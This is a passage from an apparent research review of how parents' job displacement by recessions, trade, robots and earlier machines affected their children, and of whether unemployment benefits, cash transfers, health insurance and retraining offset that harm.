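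**School funding.** Texas moves money from districts with valuable property to districts without it. In the exposed counties, property tax revenue fell by about $2,800 per pupil, yet school spending did not change. In the rest of the United States, school spending fell by 84 cents for each dollar of local property tax revenue lost to the shock. Smith therefore showed that the Texas system protected school budgets, but he didn't test whether this is why pupils did well. Stuart's results make school funding less likely to be the main difference between the two cases, because education spending did not clearly fall after the 1980–82 recession either. Smith also cites nationwide research in which the China shock increased college enrollment, even though most states lacked a system like the one in Texas.

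None of these explanations has passed a direct test. Such a test would have to apply one method to several kinds of decline, among children of the same ages, in states that differed in student aid and school funding. The strongest evidence so far is that a long local decline after 1980 reduced college completion among children who had good reason to think factory work was disappearing, so the response in Texas may depend on conditions that other regions lack.

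### Children who stay in places that don't recover

How a child fares also depends on whether the region recovers and, if it doesn't, whether the child leaves. Recovery has often been slow. Most of New England attracted no new manufacturing industries until the 1980s, about sixty years after the mills began to close. American areas exposed to the surge in Chinese imports still had fewer jobs and lower incomes in 2016. Britain's former coalfields, where mining had almost disappeared by the 1990s, consistently rank among the country's most deprived areas, according to Naked Capitalism's *The Persistent Human Costs of Deindustrialization* (2024).

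People in New England's textile towns became less likely to move away as the industry declined, although economists have traditionally expected people to leave such places until wages recover. Choi found that for every additional 10 percent of a town's workers who had been in textiles in 1900, the share of men who moved away over a decade fell by 1.5 percentage points in the 1920s and 2.2 points in the 1930s. Homeowners were more likely to leave than renters, especially if they had no mortgage, which suggests that many families stayed because they couldn't afford to move. More families shared a home with relatives instead. Older workers often went into farming, which paid less than the mills. The young people who had gained extra schooling were no more likely to leave than others, so they looked for work in the same weak economy as their parents.

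Young Texans don't appear to have moved to areas with stronger economies either. Smith had no data on where people lived as adults, so he looked at where they went to college. Pupils from exposed counties were more likely to study outside their home county, but they went to other exposed counties. Many may have adapted by changing industry instead. In research that Smith cites, the spouses and children of manufacturing workers exposed to Chinese competition were more likely to find jobs in education, social work and health care.

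## Children of workers exposed to robots and earlier machines

Factories also cut jobs when machines take over workers' tasks, which is a closer precedent for AI than a recession or the Chinese competition that took work from Texas factories. Economists studying robots in Sweden and the United States, and a machine that transformed nineteenth-century American shoemaking, found that the next generation mostly did worse. In West Germany in the 1990s, however, computers helped some people from less educated families catch up with their peers.

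### Finding the exposed parents in Sweden

*Long-Run Effects of Technological Change* (Heyman and Olsson, 2022) follows Swedish families for up to thirty years. The December 2025 version covers parents who had a job in 1990 and a child aged 7 to 15. It measures the children's earnings in 2015–2019, when they were 38 on average. Swedish registers don't record whether a robot took over anyone's work, so the researchers inferred it from the parent's industry and occupation.

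The researchers calculated how many robots each industry added between 1994 and 2004 per person it employed in 1990, and counted industries above the median as high-robot. Carmakers and producers of rubber and plastics added the most. For occupations, the researchers used a score by the economist Michael Webb, who compared job descriptions with the tasks described in robot patents. Forklift drivers score near the top and priests near the bottom.

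Both measures, robot adoption in the parent's industry and the exposure of the parent's occupation, are necessary. A forklift driver and an accountant at a car factory work in the same high-robot industry, but robots can do much more of the driver's job. A forklift driver in an industry that bought few robots has the same kind of job but was less likely to lose it to a robot. The main comparison is therefore between parents in similarly exposed occupations whose industries adopted robots at different rates.

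Among parents in highly exposed occupations, those in high-robot industries were younger, lower paid and less educated than those in low-robot industries. Heyman and Olsson therefore matched parents in high-robot industries one-to-one with parents in low-robot industries. The parents in each pair were in the same half of the occupational exposure scale and had the same sex, education, business sector and earnings percentile. They were also of similar age and worked at firms of similar size and pay. This left 166,758 of about 565,000 parents, half of them in each type of industry. Fathers in the two groups had similar scores on the military's cognitive ability test, which the researchers had not used for matching, so selection on ability is unlikely to explain the results.

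An industry's robot purchases may also reflect how well its business is doing, which affects parents' pay directly. Heyman and Olsson therefore used average robot adoption in the same industries in seven other European countries as an instrumental variable for adoption in Sweden. Swedish business conditions are unlikely to determine how many robots German or Italian factories buy. The method fails if a change across Europe, such as cheaper imports, affected both an industry's robot purchases and its workers' prospects.

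### Which children lost ground

Among parents in highly exposed occupations, the rank–rank slope was 0.117 in low-robot industries and 0.147, about 25 percent higher, in high-robot industries. The instrumental-variable estimate of this difference was slightly larger. Among parents in less exposed occupations, the slope did not differ between low-robot and high-robot industries.

A steeper slope could mean that rich children gained or that poor children lost. The estimates point to a loss among poor children, because they also include a general drop of 2.34 ranks for the children of highly exposed parents in high-robot industries:

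effect on the child's rank = −2.34 + 0.030 × the parent's rank

A child whose parent was at rank 10 would end up about 2 ranks lower, and one whose parent was at rank 50 would end up about 0.8 ranks lower. The loss disappears at around rank 78.

The estimates below compare children of parents in high-robot industries with children of similar parents in low-robot ones:

| Outcome for the child | Parent's occupation highly exposed | Parent's occupation less exposed |
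|---|---|---|
| Reached the top earnings quarter, if the parent was in the bottom quarter | −2.4 points | No clear effect |
| Adult earnings | −1.8% | No clear effect |
| Attended university for at least two years | −1.0 points, borderline | +1.6 points |
| Received social benefits, or a family member did | +0.4 points | −0.2 points, borderline |

Heyman and Olsson calculate that the 2.4-point fall means children were about 14.5 percent less likely to rise from the bottom quarter to the top. The percentage is rougher than the figure in points because they divided by a constant from their statistical model rather than by the share of children from the bottom quarter who reached the top.

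The table shows averages, but the effects differed greatly by family income. Heyman and Olsson divided the highly exposed parents into four earnings groups and found that children from the lower half lost about two earnings ranks. Children of low-income parents also had lower high-school grades, were less likely to attend university and were more likely to be unemployed as adults. Children from high-income families showed none of these effects. Sons and daughters were affected about equally.

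The two-rank loss in Sweden is smaller than the three to four ranks that Uguccioni found among young Canadian children whose parents became unemployed. But many of the exposed Swedish parents probably kept their jobs, so the average may combine larger losses in some families with none in others.

### Robots or something else?

The most serious alternative explanation is that high-robot industries were struggling for other reasons. Heyman and Olsson tested this by comparing firms within the same industry, since an industry-wide slump can't explain a gap between them. They looked at parents who had worked for the same employer in both 1990 and 1997, and used customs records to identify which firms imported robots or other automation equipment in 1997. Among parents in highly exposed occupations, the slope was again 0.030 higher at firms that imported automation equipment, while there was no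 difference for parents in less exposed ones.

This test relies on import records, which miss robots made in Sweden, where the manufacturer ABB has a large factory, and its sample leaves out parents who had already left their employer by 1997. The researchers also tried using whether the chief executive had a civil engineering degree as an instrument for firms' purchases. It predicted robot imports too poorly for those estimates to be informative, but it worked better for automation equipment in general.

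Sweden's economic crisis is another possible explanation, since the unemployment rate almost tripled between 1991 and 1994, to about 11 percent. But robots had similar effects on mobility whether or not the parent had been unemployed in those years.

As another check, Heyman and Olsson replaced each occupation's robot score with a recent rating of its exposure to AI. The AI systems behind these ratings did not exist in the 1990s, so they could not have harmed the parents' jobs then. The AI ratings did not produce a similar pattern, since robot adoption in an industry changed the slope by about the same amount whether or not the parent's occupation now counts as exposed to AI. A similar pattern might have appeared if the original result came from something unrelated to robots.

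Children of parents in AI-exposed occupations ranked about 3.4 places higher than others, while children of parents in robot-exposed occupations ranked lower. This supports the robot explanation only moderately, because AI-exposed occupations employ a different kind of parent. The comparison can't show how AI affects families today, since none of these parents had to compete with it. *When Robots Enter the Workplace*, Heyman and Olsson's 2026 summary of their research, leaves open whether AI will make these effects stronger or weaker.

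Based on these checks, robots are the most likely cause of at least part of the harm. The comparison within industries is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on what happened to manufacturing as a whole.

### Lost income or an inherited trade?

Robots could harm children by reducing their parents' income, or by reducing jobs in the occupations they would have followed their parents into. Between 1991 and 2004, low-income parents in highly exposed occupations had slower earnings growth if they worked in industries with many robots. They were also more likely to leave the labor force, take sick leave and receive social benefits. They were no more likely to be unemployed, so unemployment figures alone would have missed much of the harm. Parents in the top quarter of earners gained from working in these industries.

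Heyman and Olsson consider the parents' losses the main cause of the children's losses, because low-income families lost the most in both generations. They did not measure family spending or stress, so they can't tell how a parent's losses affected the child.

When a highly exposed parent worked in a high-robot industry, the child was 1.9 percentage points more likely to have a robot-exposed occupation. A rough calculation suggests that this matters little. Even if such jobs placed people 15 ranks lower, the increase would reduce the average by only about 0.3 ranks, compared with a measured drop of 0.8. Children from rich and poor families were also about equally likely to follow a parent into a high-robot industry, but only the poorer children did worse.

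The researchers also split the children by whether their occupation was in the same half of the exposure scale as their parent's. The slope became clearly steeper only among those in the opposite half from their parent. This suggests that children could be harmed without entering their parent's kind of work. But robots may have influenced which occupation a child chose, so the two groups may not be comparable.

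### Robots and mobility in American regions

American researchers have compared places instead of parents. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

Berger and Engzell (2022), in *Industrial automation and intergenerational income mobility in the United States*, tested whether children in places more exposed to robots had less chance of moving up. They compared 722 local labor markets, using tax data on children born in the early 1980s. Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, children from the poorer half of families ranked 0.9 to 1.5 ranks lower in income as adults. That is about a tenth of the difference between Charlotte, one of the worst American cities for upward mobility, and San Jose, one of the best.

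Children who grow up in a robot-exposed area could do badly because of their childhood there or because they find few good jobs later. To separate the two, Berger and Engzell used estimates for children whose families had moved into an area at different ages before 16. A child who arrived at 4 and one who arrived at 14 face the same local job market as adults, but the first spent ten more years growing up there. The harm increased with the number of years spent in a robot-exposed area, so it must have begun in childhood. The test used incomes at age 26, which is early to judge a career.

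In the United States, unlike in Sweden, the losses fell mainly on sons. Berger and Engzell had expected this because robots mostly replaced factory work that men traditionally did. Both studies used robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, but the American study didn't compare matched families and measured differences between places at only one time. Robot-exposed areas were concentrated in the old industrial regions of the Midwest and Northeast, which had other problems. Berger and Engzell controlled for manufacturing employment in 1980, among other things, but can't rule out every such cause.

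Guo (2022), in *Hollowing Out of Opportunity*, studied automation more broadly, including the decline since 1980 of jobs that paid decent wages to people without much education. In areas where technology could replace more of this work, children from poor and middle-class families were less likely to rise above their parents and more likely to fall below them. The losses therefore reached beyond the poorer half of the income distribution, where Berger and Engzell focused.

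Heyman and Olsson compared 284 Swedish municipalities in a similar way and found no effect on mobility. They argue that local averages mix families that robots harmed with families that robots helped. The method may also be too weak to detect the effect. Only about 15 percent of the parents in their full sample worked in high-robot industries. Doubling that share in a municipality would make its slope only about 0.003 steeper, and the margin of error was several times as large. The municipal result is some evidence against large additional harm to neighbors' children, but it doesn't contradict the results for individual families.

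### Computers and family background in West Germany

Computers seem to have made family background less important for some German workers. Arntz, Lipowski and colleagues (2025), in *Computers as Stepping Stones?*, found that the spread of computers in the 1990s gave people with less educated parents better access to occupations that adopted the technology, and narrowed the pay gap within those occupations. Their 2022 working paper gives more detail. They counted parents as less educated if neither had the *Abitur*, the qualification for entering university. Such parents often have low incomes, but the study did not classify families by income.

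The share of West German workers who mainly used computers or computer-controlled tools rose from 16 percent in 1992 to 38 percent in 1999. Until the early 1990s, people with less educated parents earned 5 to 9 percent less than others with the same level of qualification. By the 2000s, that gap had almost disappeared.

Well-educated parents pass on contacts and knowledge of an occupation. When computers change the work, much of this knowledge becomes outdated and the worker's own skills matter more, which could narrow the pay gap between people with more and less educated parents. To test this, Arntz and colleagues followed people who stayed in the same occupation while it adopted computers at different speeds. This method accounts for lasting differences in ability between workers. Among people with an *Abitur*, each rise of 10 percentage points in an occupation's computer use raised the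 pay of those with less educated parents by about 2 percent more than the pay of those with more educated parents. At that rate, the increase in computer use between 1992 and 1999 would have raised their relative pay by more than 4 percent, nearly enough to close the original 5 percent gap in this group.

Much of the gain seems to have come through promotions. In occupations with little computer use, people with an *Abitur* started on similar pay whatever their background, but after ten years those from less educated families earned roughly 20 percent less. People from educated families were also almost twice as likely to become managers. In occupations with heavy computer use, the two groups' pay rose together, and their chances of becoming managers were similar.

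People without an *Abitur* did not clearly benefit once the researchers accounted for who chose which occupation. This seriously limits how many people gained, because only 19 percent of workers with less educated parents had an *Abitur* in 1989. Across all workers, the pay gap by family background fell from about 18 percent in 1989 to 12 percent in 2012. Arntz and colleagues attribute 5.8 points of the narrowing to smaller gaps among people without an *Abitur*, and only 1.6 points to smaller gaps among people with one. Computers therefore probably explain only a small part of the overall narrowing, though the estimated split between the two groups is imprecise.

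The pay estimates also cover only full-time workers, so they leave out anyone who lost work because of computers. Within those limits, the finding is strong evidence that a new technology can weaken the advantages of coming from an educated family.

### Shoemakers and their children

In the late nineteenth century, the McKay stitcher, a machine that sewed soles onto shoes, allowed American factories to replace skilled craftsmen with less-skilled workers. The patent's owners licensed the machine in only a few counties, but railroads and other transport carried the cheaper shoes to the rest of the country. Shoemakers with good transport links to those counties therefore faced more competition than those in remote places. *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States* (2024), a dissertation by William Cockriel, uses this difference to measure the machine's effects.

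Cockriel (2023) found that fewer sons in the exposed places followed their fathers into shoemaking, and that shoemakers' children entered lower-income occupations. He estimates that the most exposed shoemakers lost the equivalent of 2.2 years of wages over their lifetimes, and their children 2.5 years. He used a model to infer the trade's lost value from how many people left it, not from recorded earnings, so these estimates are less certain than the finding about the children's occupations.

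The children lost at least as much as their fathers, even though they had more time to choose another line of work. A shoemaker's son had expected to inherit skills that took years to learn and that he couldn't easily use elsewhere. Leaving the declining trade may still have been his best choice, but it did not protect him from a loss. In Finland, Huttunen and Riukula likewise found that children of displaced fathers lost useful connections to their fathers' workplaces.

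The machine also created factory jobs for workers from poorer and less educated families than those of earlier shoemakers. Whether those jobs improved their children's chances depends on what the families could have earned otherwise, which Cockriel's findings on shoemakers' children don't cover. Boots and shoes were also a large trade in England. The Economic History Society's *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain* gives preliminary figures of about 110,000 men displaced and 30,000 women left unemployed by machines there between 1851 and 1911.

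### What distinguishes the machines

The studies of Sweden and of American shoemaking examined what happened to children when machines took over their parents' work. The German study examined what happened when people from different families used computers in their own work. The German result seems to conflict with the others, but both effects could occur in one family. If a computer eliminates a typist's job while her daughter is at school, the daughter may grow up with less money. But if the daughter becomes an engineer, computers may help her keep pace with colleagues whose parents were engineers.

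It also matters whether a machine replaces a worker's skills or makes them more valuable. The stitcher replaced a craft, and the children of workers who practiced it fared worse. In Sweden, robots harmed the children of parents whose tasks the robots could perform. In the same high-robot industries, children of parents in less exposed occupations became more likely to attend university. Robots had opposite effects on these two groups, so it makes little sense to classify a whole technology as good or bad for opportunity.

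Education may explain the difference between the German and Swedish findings. In Germany, the clear gains from computers went to people who had qualified for university, and the pay gap narrowed among them. In Sweden, robots made university attendance less likely among children of low-income parents in exposed jobs. A technology could therefore reward educated people from modest families while reducing the number of children from such families who get that education. In Texas, too, low-income pupils were no more likely to go to college after the China shock. The link between the findings remains a hypothesis because no study has yet followed the same families from a machine's effect on the parent's job to the child's use of new technology at work.

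## Did income support and insurance protect children?

In Sweden, the children who lost most when robots spread came from low-income families, whose parents had also lost most. If lost income causes much of the harm, replacing some of it should protect children. The most direct test comes from Brazil, where researchers compared displaced parents who narrowly qualified for unemployment benefits with those who narrowly missed qualifying. Most other evidence is about payments to poor families, many of whom had not lost a job.

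### Unemployment benefits in Brazil

Britto and colleagues first measured the harm that benefits would need to offset. In the two years after a parent's layoff, children's school enrollment fell by 0.4 percentage points, compared with a usual dropout rate of about 6 percent. The share of pupils who were too old for their grade rose by 0.5 points, from 18 percent. Among poorer families, whom the researchers could follow for longer through a welfare registry, both effects had grown to about 1.5 points six years after the layoff. Teenagers were also 1.5 points less likely to reach the final grade of high school if a parent lost a job in the three years before they were due to finish.

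Brazil's unemployment insurance rules make it possible to compare similar families with and without benefits. A worker who has already claimed the insurance can claim again only if at least sixteen months have passed between the two layoffs. Few workers can control the date of a layoff precisely, so families of workers laid off a week before the cutoff should be like those of workers laid off a week after it in everything except the benefits. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Comparing all parents who received benefits with all who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups have different work histories.

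The researchers compared eligible and ineligible parents whose second layoff fell within 60 days of the cutoff. The two groups had similar characteristics, and their children were about equally likely to be in school two years before the layoff. Eligible parents were 64 percentage points more likely to receive benefits and got an average of 2.7 more months of payments, at about 85 percent of their old wage.

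| Outcome for the child | Effect of a parent's layoff | Effect of eligibility for benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in school, older pupils | About −1 point | +1.4 points |
| Enrolled in school, younger pupils | Small drop | No clear effect |
| Too old for the grade | +0.5 points | No clear effect |
| Entered a youth correctional facility (boys) | +33% | −49% |
| Became a teenage mother | +18% | No clear effect |
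| Social background of classmates' families, private-school pupils | −0.04 SD | +0.09 SD |

Benefits helped keep teenagers in school, though the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points. Among the families in this test, a parent's layoff lowered enrollment by 1.8 points over three years, and Britto and colleagues conclude that benefits offset nearly all of this loss. That conclusion may overstate the benefits' effect, because the 1.8 points is an average across parents with and without benefits. If half of the parents were eligible, the loss would have been about 2.5 points without benefits and 1.1 points with them, so eligibility would have prevented just over half of the 2.5-point loss.

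Even half is a large effect for payments this small. Eligibility was worth about 1,840 reais, while a layoff cost these parents about 5,160 reais a year for three years, so the payments replaced only about 12 percent of the loss. Britto and colleagues think the payments helped so much because they came in the first months after the layoff, when families needed cash most.

The other results are less certain. Without benefits, only about 0.8 percent of boys entered a correctional facility, and the estimated reduction could be anywhere from about 5 percent to more than 90 percent. The test could also have missed a real improvement in grade delay. A layoff raised younger pupils' delay by at most about 1 point, and the estimate for them had a standard error of 0.7 points, so even complete protection might not have been statistically significant.

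Benefits also lengthened unemployment by about 11 weeks, so children might have gained from having a parent at home rather than from the money. Adjusting for time out of work left the enrollment estimate unchanged at 1.4 points. This favors the income explanation, but the adjustment is imperfect because the benefits affected how long parents stayed out of work.

Britto and colleagues estimate that the extra schooling would eventually bring the government about 14 centavos in taxes for each real of benefits. That estimate depends on assumptions about the children's future wages, which nobody has yet observed. Previous research put the cost of recipients working less at about 22 centavos per real.

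These parents were unusual in having lost two formal jobs within about a year and a half, and the main test covered only children in the welfare registry, which includes roughly the poorer half of the population. The researchers left out the highest-earning quarter of parents, for whom benefits replaced only half of the old wage. Brazilian benefits last three to five months, about as long as in most American states, but usually replace more of the wage. The result is good evidence that short-term support can keep poor teenagers in school, but weaker evidence about families in which a parent loses a twenty-year career, because most of their loss comes after the benefits end.

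### More and less generous American states

Stuart tested, on a much larger scale, whether the 1980–82 recession did less lasting damage to children in states with more generous public benefits. In his 2017 draft, he ranked states by the benefits they paid per resident in 1970, after adjusting for differences in income, education, age and other population characteristics. These benefits included unemployment insurance, welfare payments, food stamps, disability benefits and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes.

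Among children aged 10 or younger in 1979, the recession's effect on four-year degrees was 32 percent smaller in the more generous states. But a gap at least that large would appear about half the time if generosity made no difference, and modest changes to the data and method can reverse its direction. States that sent more of their money to poor counties did not do reliably better.

This is very weak evidence that benefits failed. By a rough calculation, the 2017 estimate is consistent with anything from complete protection in the generous states to harm more than 50% larger than in the less generous ones. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of benefits from other differences between states. The appendix to Stuart's published paper classifies Michigan and Pennsylvania as more generous and Indiana and Ohio as less generous, but these states also differed in their industries,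 unions and universities. Some of the money also went to retired or disabled people without children at home.

The differences in benefits may have been too small to matter much. Hershbein and Stuart (2022) found that after American recessions, government transfers replaced an average of 16 percent of lost earnings in hard-hit areas. The increase in transfers came mainly from unemployment insurance at first, and later from medical, retirement and disability payments. Suppose, hypothetically, that generous states replaced 20 percent of lost earnings and other states replaced 12 percent. Families would still bear 80 percent of the loss in the generous states and 88 percent in the others, so their remaining loss would be only 9 percent smaller in the generous states. A test that can't distinguish a 32 percent gap from zero is unlikely to detect the effect of such a small difference.

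The American and Brazilian results are therefore compatible. Britto and colleagues knew which parents had lost a job and which of them could claim benefits, and they measured the children's schooling within three years. Stuart had to look for the combined effect of all benefits, decades later, among people whose families may never have received any.

### Payments to poor families in the United States

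Studies of American programs for poor families cover much longer periods than the Brazilian study, in one case whole lifetimes. The program most like insurance against a lost wage was the mothers' pension, which many states paid between 1911 and 1935 to poor mothers raising children without a husband's earnings. Most recipients were widows. The pension typically raised a family's income by an eighth to a quarter and lasted about three years.

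Aizer, Eli and colleagues (2016) used census, military and death records to trace about 16,000 sons of women who had applied for these pensions. Sons whose mothers received a pension lived about a year longer than sons whose mothers were rejected, completed about a third of a year more schooling and earned about 14 percent more as young adults. Officials usually rejected mothers because they seemed to have enough money already, so the rejected families were probably somewhat better off. This makes the comparison more likely to understate the benefit than to exaggerate it. But the same payment might achieve less today, because families then had almost no other public support and boys could leave school early for work.

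American counties introduced food stamps, which help poor families buy groceries, at different times between 1961 and 1975. Hoynes, Schanzenbach and Almond (2016) compared people who were very young when their county introduced the program with people whose county introduced it later in their lives. Access from before birth to age 5 improved a combined measure of obesity, high blood pressure, diabetes and related conditions in adulthood by about 0.3 standard deviations. Women who had early access were also more likely to be economically self-sufficient.

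The survey behind those estimates followed only a few thousand people. Bailey, Hoynes and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with records of more than 17 million Americans, from the same census and Social Security sources that Stuart used. They found that food stamps raised a combined measure of education and skills by 0.06 standard deviations, and economic self-sufficiency by 0.03, for children whose families took them up. These gains are small for any one child, but with such a large sample they are unlikely to be due to chance.

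The earned income tax credit raises the incomes of low-paid workers with children. Dahl and Lochner (2012) used increases in the credit, mostly in the 1990s, to estimate how additional income affects children's test scores. After each increase, a family with similar earnings received a larger credit, and how much larger depended on its earnings. They estimated that an additional $1,000 of income raised mathematics and reading scores by 0.06 standard deviations. Lundstrom (2017) found an error in their coding of family income, and correcting it reduced the estimate to about 0.04 standard deviations.

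The credit also appears to have had lasting effects. Bastian and Michelmore (2018) found that an additional $1,000 of the credit when children were 13 to 18 increased their college completion by 4.2 percent and their earnings as young adults by 2.2 percent. They attribute most of this to the credit encouraging parents to work and earn more. Kleven (2024) disputes that the credit did much to increase employment. He argues that employment rose in the 1990s largely because of welfare reform and a strong economy, which came around the time of the credit's largest expansion. If he is right, those changes may also explain some of the gains attributed to the credit.

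The largest estimates come from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina, which opened a casino in the 1990s and began sharing the profits equally among its members. Each adult received about $4,000 a year. Researchers were already following 1,420 local children, about a quarter of them Native American. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2010) compared children who were young when the payments began with those who were almost grown, and used non-Native children to account for other changes in the area. Among children from the poorest households, an additional $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education by age 21.

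This is a very large effect for the amount of money, and the parents' income may not explain all of it. The tribe also set aside payments for each child, released at 18 to those who had finished high school and at 21 to the others, which gave teenagers their own reason to graduate. The payments were also permanent, so families could plan around them as they could not with a few months of unemployment benefits.

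Extra money does not always help children. Stuart's review of earlier research cites a study of housing vouchers and another of a land lottery in Georgia before the Civil War. Neither found that the family's gain affected children's long-run outcomes. He also cites a study of American lottery winners in which only very large wins raised children's college attendance. This is consistent with Hilger's view that American parents spend little of any extra income on college. The programs with better results gave money to poor families over several years, often when children were small, but nobody has shown that these features explain the difference.

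### A randomized trial of cash from birth

All of these studies depend on finding families who are similar except for the payments. Baby's First Years, an American trial, instead assigned payments at random. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results when the children were 4. The researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line from maternity wards in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and Minneapolis–St. Paul in 2018 and 2019. Of these, 400 received $333 a month and the other 600 received $20 a month. The mothers could spend the money however they liked.

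After four years, the larger payments had no statistically significant effect on the children's language, behavior problems, or self-control and related mental skills. They also made no clear difference to early reading skills, visual reasoning or diagnoses of developmental conditions. An earlier result had suggested that the payments changed infants' brain activity in the first year, but there was no statistically significant difference at age 4.

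The Duke Center for Child and Family Policy's *Regular, Monthly Unconditional Cash Gift Increases Families' Time and Money on Children* (2025) reports that mothers who received larger payments spent more money on their children and more time on early learning activities with them. But Noble and colleagues note that the money did not reduce material hardship or parents' stress, or improve mothers' mental health. If poverty harms children mainly by putting their parents under strain, payments that don't reduce that strain are unlikely to help much.

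A newer finding is more favorable. According to *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging*, a September 2026 summary from Duke University's population research institute (DUPRI), the larger payments caused a small change in a marker of the children's biological aging. The marker is based on chemical changes that regulate how genes work. Other research links similar changes in the marker to better health in adulthood, but the trial has not yet measured any improvement in the children's health.

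Limited statistical precision may partly explain why this trial found so little when research on tax credits and food stamps had found gains. The researchers expected an effect of at least 0.20 SD and chose the number of families needed to detect it. The two payments differ by $3,756 a year. At the corrected tax-credit estimate of 0.04 SD per $1,000, that difference would raise test scores by about 0.15 SD, or closer to 0.10 SD after allowing for inflation. The trial could easily have missed an effect of that size, so its results are evidence only against large early gains.

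The children's age when tested could matter too. Most research on the tax credit measured children who were in school, and research on early food stamps measured gains in adults. Money that has no visible effect at age 4 might have one later, for instance by helping a family stay near a good school. The trial's analysis plan, Baby's First Years (2024), includes new tests at ages 6 and 8. Since the payments continued until the children were about six, these tests should show whether a longer period of support had more effect.

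The payments also differed in form. Families could spend food stamps only on food, and parents had to work to receive the tax credit. If the tax credit helped children because it led their parents to work and earn more, cash without conditions would not have the same effect. The trial also coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the federal government sent large payments to families in both groups. An additional $313 a month may have mattered less than usual during those years.

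The trial is still the strongest evidence on what regular cash does for very young American children in poverty, because it randomly assigned which families received more. The studies of older programs lasted longer and some were much larger, but their results are only as reliable as their comparison groups. The trial should lower expectations of quick improvements from cash, but it offers little evidence about teenagers, whom the Brazilian benefits helped most.

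### Health insurance for children

Public insurance can replace the coverage that American children lose when a parent loses a job. Medicaid and the related Children's Health Insurance Program cover children in families with low or moderate incomes, whether or not their parents work. Schaller and Zerpa found that public insurance covered children when their parents lost their jobs.

Brown, Kowalski and Lurie (2020) studied the long-term effects of this coverage. States expanded eligibility at different times in the 1980s and 1990s, so children could be eligible for very different lengths of time depending on when and where they were born. The study used tax records to compare these children up to age 28. Those with more years of eligibility were more likely to go to college and less likely to die young. They also paid more tax and claimed less of the earned income tax credit, and the women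 earned more. By the time the children were 28, the government had recovered 58 cents of each dollar it had spent on their coverage.

That is strong evidence for insuring poor children, but Brown and colleagues did not separately examine children whose parents had lost a job. Insurance pays for treatment and protects families from medical bills, but it doesn't replace the lost wage or remove the strain at home. Disadvantaged children, who are the most likely to qualify for public insurance, still had more injuries and mental disorders after their fathers lost their jobs. Coverage may have limited these problems, but it did not prevent them.

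Unemployment benefits can also help families stay insured. Using changes in US states' benefit rules, Kuka (2020) found that higher unemployment benefits increased health insurance coverage and the use of medical care among people at risk of losing work. The study covered adults, so any positive effect on their children is an inference.

### When a family has just lost a wage

Research on poor families can show that money, food or insurance during childhood improves adult lives, and that some of the gains take decades to appear. This research is most relevant to families who were poor before a layoff or become poor after it. In Canada, the United States and Brazil, the children of poor families suffered most from a parent's job loss, and in Denmark the harm fell mainly on infants in families with few assets.

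These findings are harder to apply to families that were not poor before losing a job. Giving more money to a family with a low but steady income is different from replacing part of a sudden loss. Suppose a layoff cuts a family's income from $80,000 to $50,000. The family still has far more than the mothers in Baby's First Years, but it may have a mortgage that it can't pay on $50,000. A few thousand dollars might let the children stay in their home and school, which could help them more than the same amount did in the trial. But if the family has savings or can easily cut its spending, the money might help less.

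Money may also be the wrong remedy for some of the harm. If stress explains the fall in Norwegian teenagers' grades, as Carneiro and colleagues suspect, benefits could relieve worry about bills but couldn't restore a parent's career or sense of purpose. The Brazilian study can't show how much this matters elsewhere, because it covered mostly poor families, for whom lack of money was probably the more urgent problem.

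Eligibility rules matter as much as benefit amounts. A parent with no earnings for a whole year can't claim the earned income tax credit, so it doesn't help the families in the worst position. A parent who finds new work at much lower pay can claim it only if the family's income is low enough. Food stamps reach families without any earnings, but a partner's wage or modest savings can disqualify them. Unemployment insurance covers many middle-income families, but only for a few months, while the loss of earnings can last for decades. A parent whose pay falls from $80,000 to $60,000 may therefore lose a quarter of the family's income for good and qualify for none of these programs.

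## Did retraining, schooling and local investment protect children?

Retraining is meant to raise a displaced parent's pay long after unemployment benefits run out. Other policies are meant to help the child directly, through schools and student aid, or to bring good jobs back to the family's area. Several of these policies have worked, but almost none of the evidence comes from studies of displaced workers' children.

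### Retraining the parent

From 1962 until Congress let it lapse in 2022, Trade Adjustment Assistance offered support to US workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. It typically paid about $7,500 a year for training and about $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits during the course. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) used the earnings records of almost 300,000 displaced workers to test whether the program raised their pay.

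Hyman relied on the fact that some government investigators were much stricter than others in deciding whether trade had caused a layoff. The Labor Department assigned cases mainly by workload and by experience with an industry, so among workers from the same industry, getting a lenient investigator was largely a matter of luck. Workers with lenient and strict investigators had earned similar amounts before their layoffs. A simple comparison of approved and rejected workers would have been misleading, because approved workers came from industries with more foreign competition and might have done worse anyway.

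An example with invented numbers shows how this reveals the program's effect. Suppose lenient investigators approve 70 percent of cases and strict ones 50 percent, and workers with lenient investigators later earn $2,000 more on average. Only 20 in every 100 workers are approved because they got a lenient investigator, so the whole difference must come from them. Approval raises their earnings by an average of $2,000 ÷ 0.20 = $10,000.

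Hyman found that workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years after the decision they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who were not approved. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. By the tenth year, the two groups had the same annual earnings. The gain faded only in states where training was short. Hyman attributes this to short courses teaching skills that soon went out of date, though states with longer training may also have differed in other ways.

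An earlier evaluation was much less favorable. *Did TAA Improve Participants' Outcomes?*, which summarizes it, reports that participants did worse than matched unemployed workers for the first two years because they were training instead of working. They had nearly caught up after four years, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026), but the evaluation still estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. Its four years of data were too short to capture most of the gains Hyman found, and many participants finished training during the Great Recession. Hyman's comparison is also less vulnerable to selection bias. But his estimate mainly applies to borderline cases from stand-alone factories, and he excluded anyone who had earned $50,000 or more a year, so it is weak evidence about well-paid office workers.

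### Did the parents' gains reach their children?

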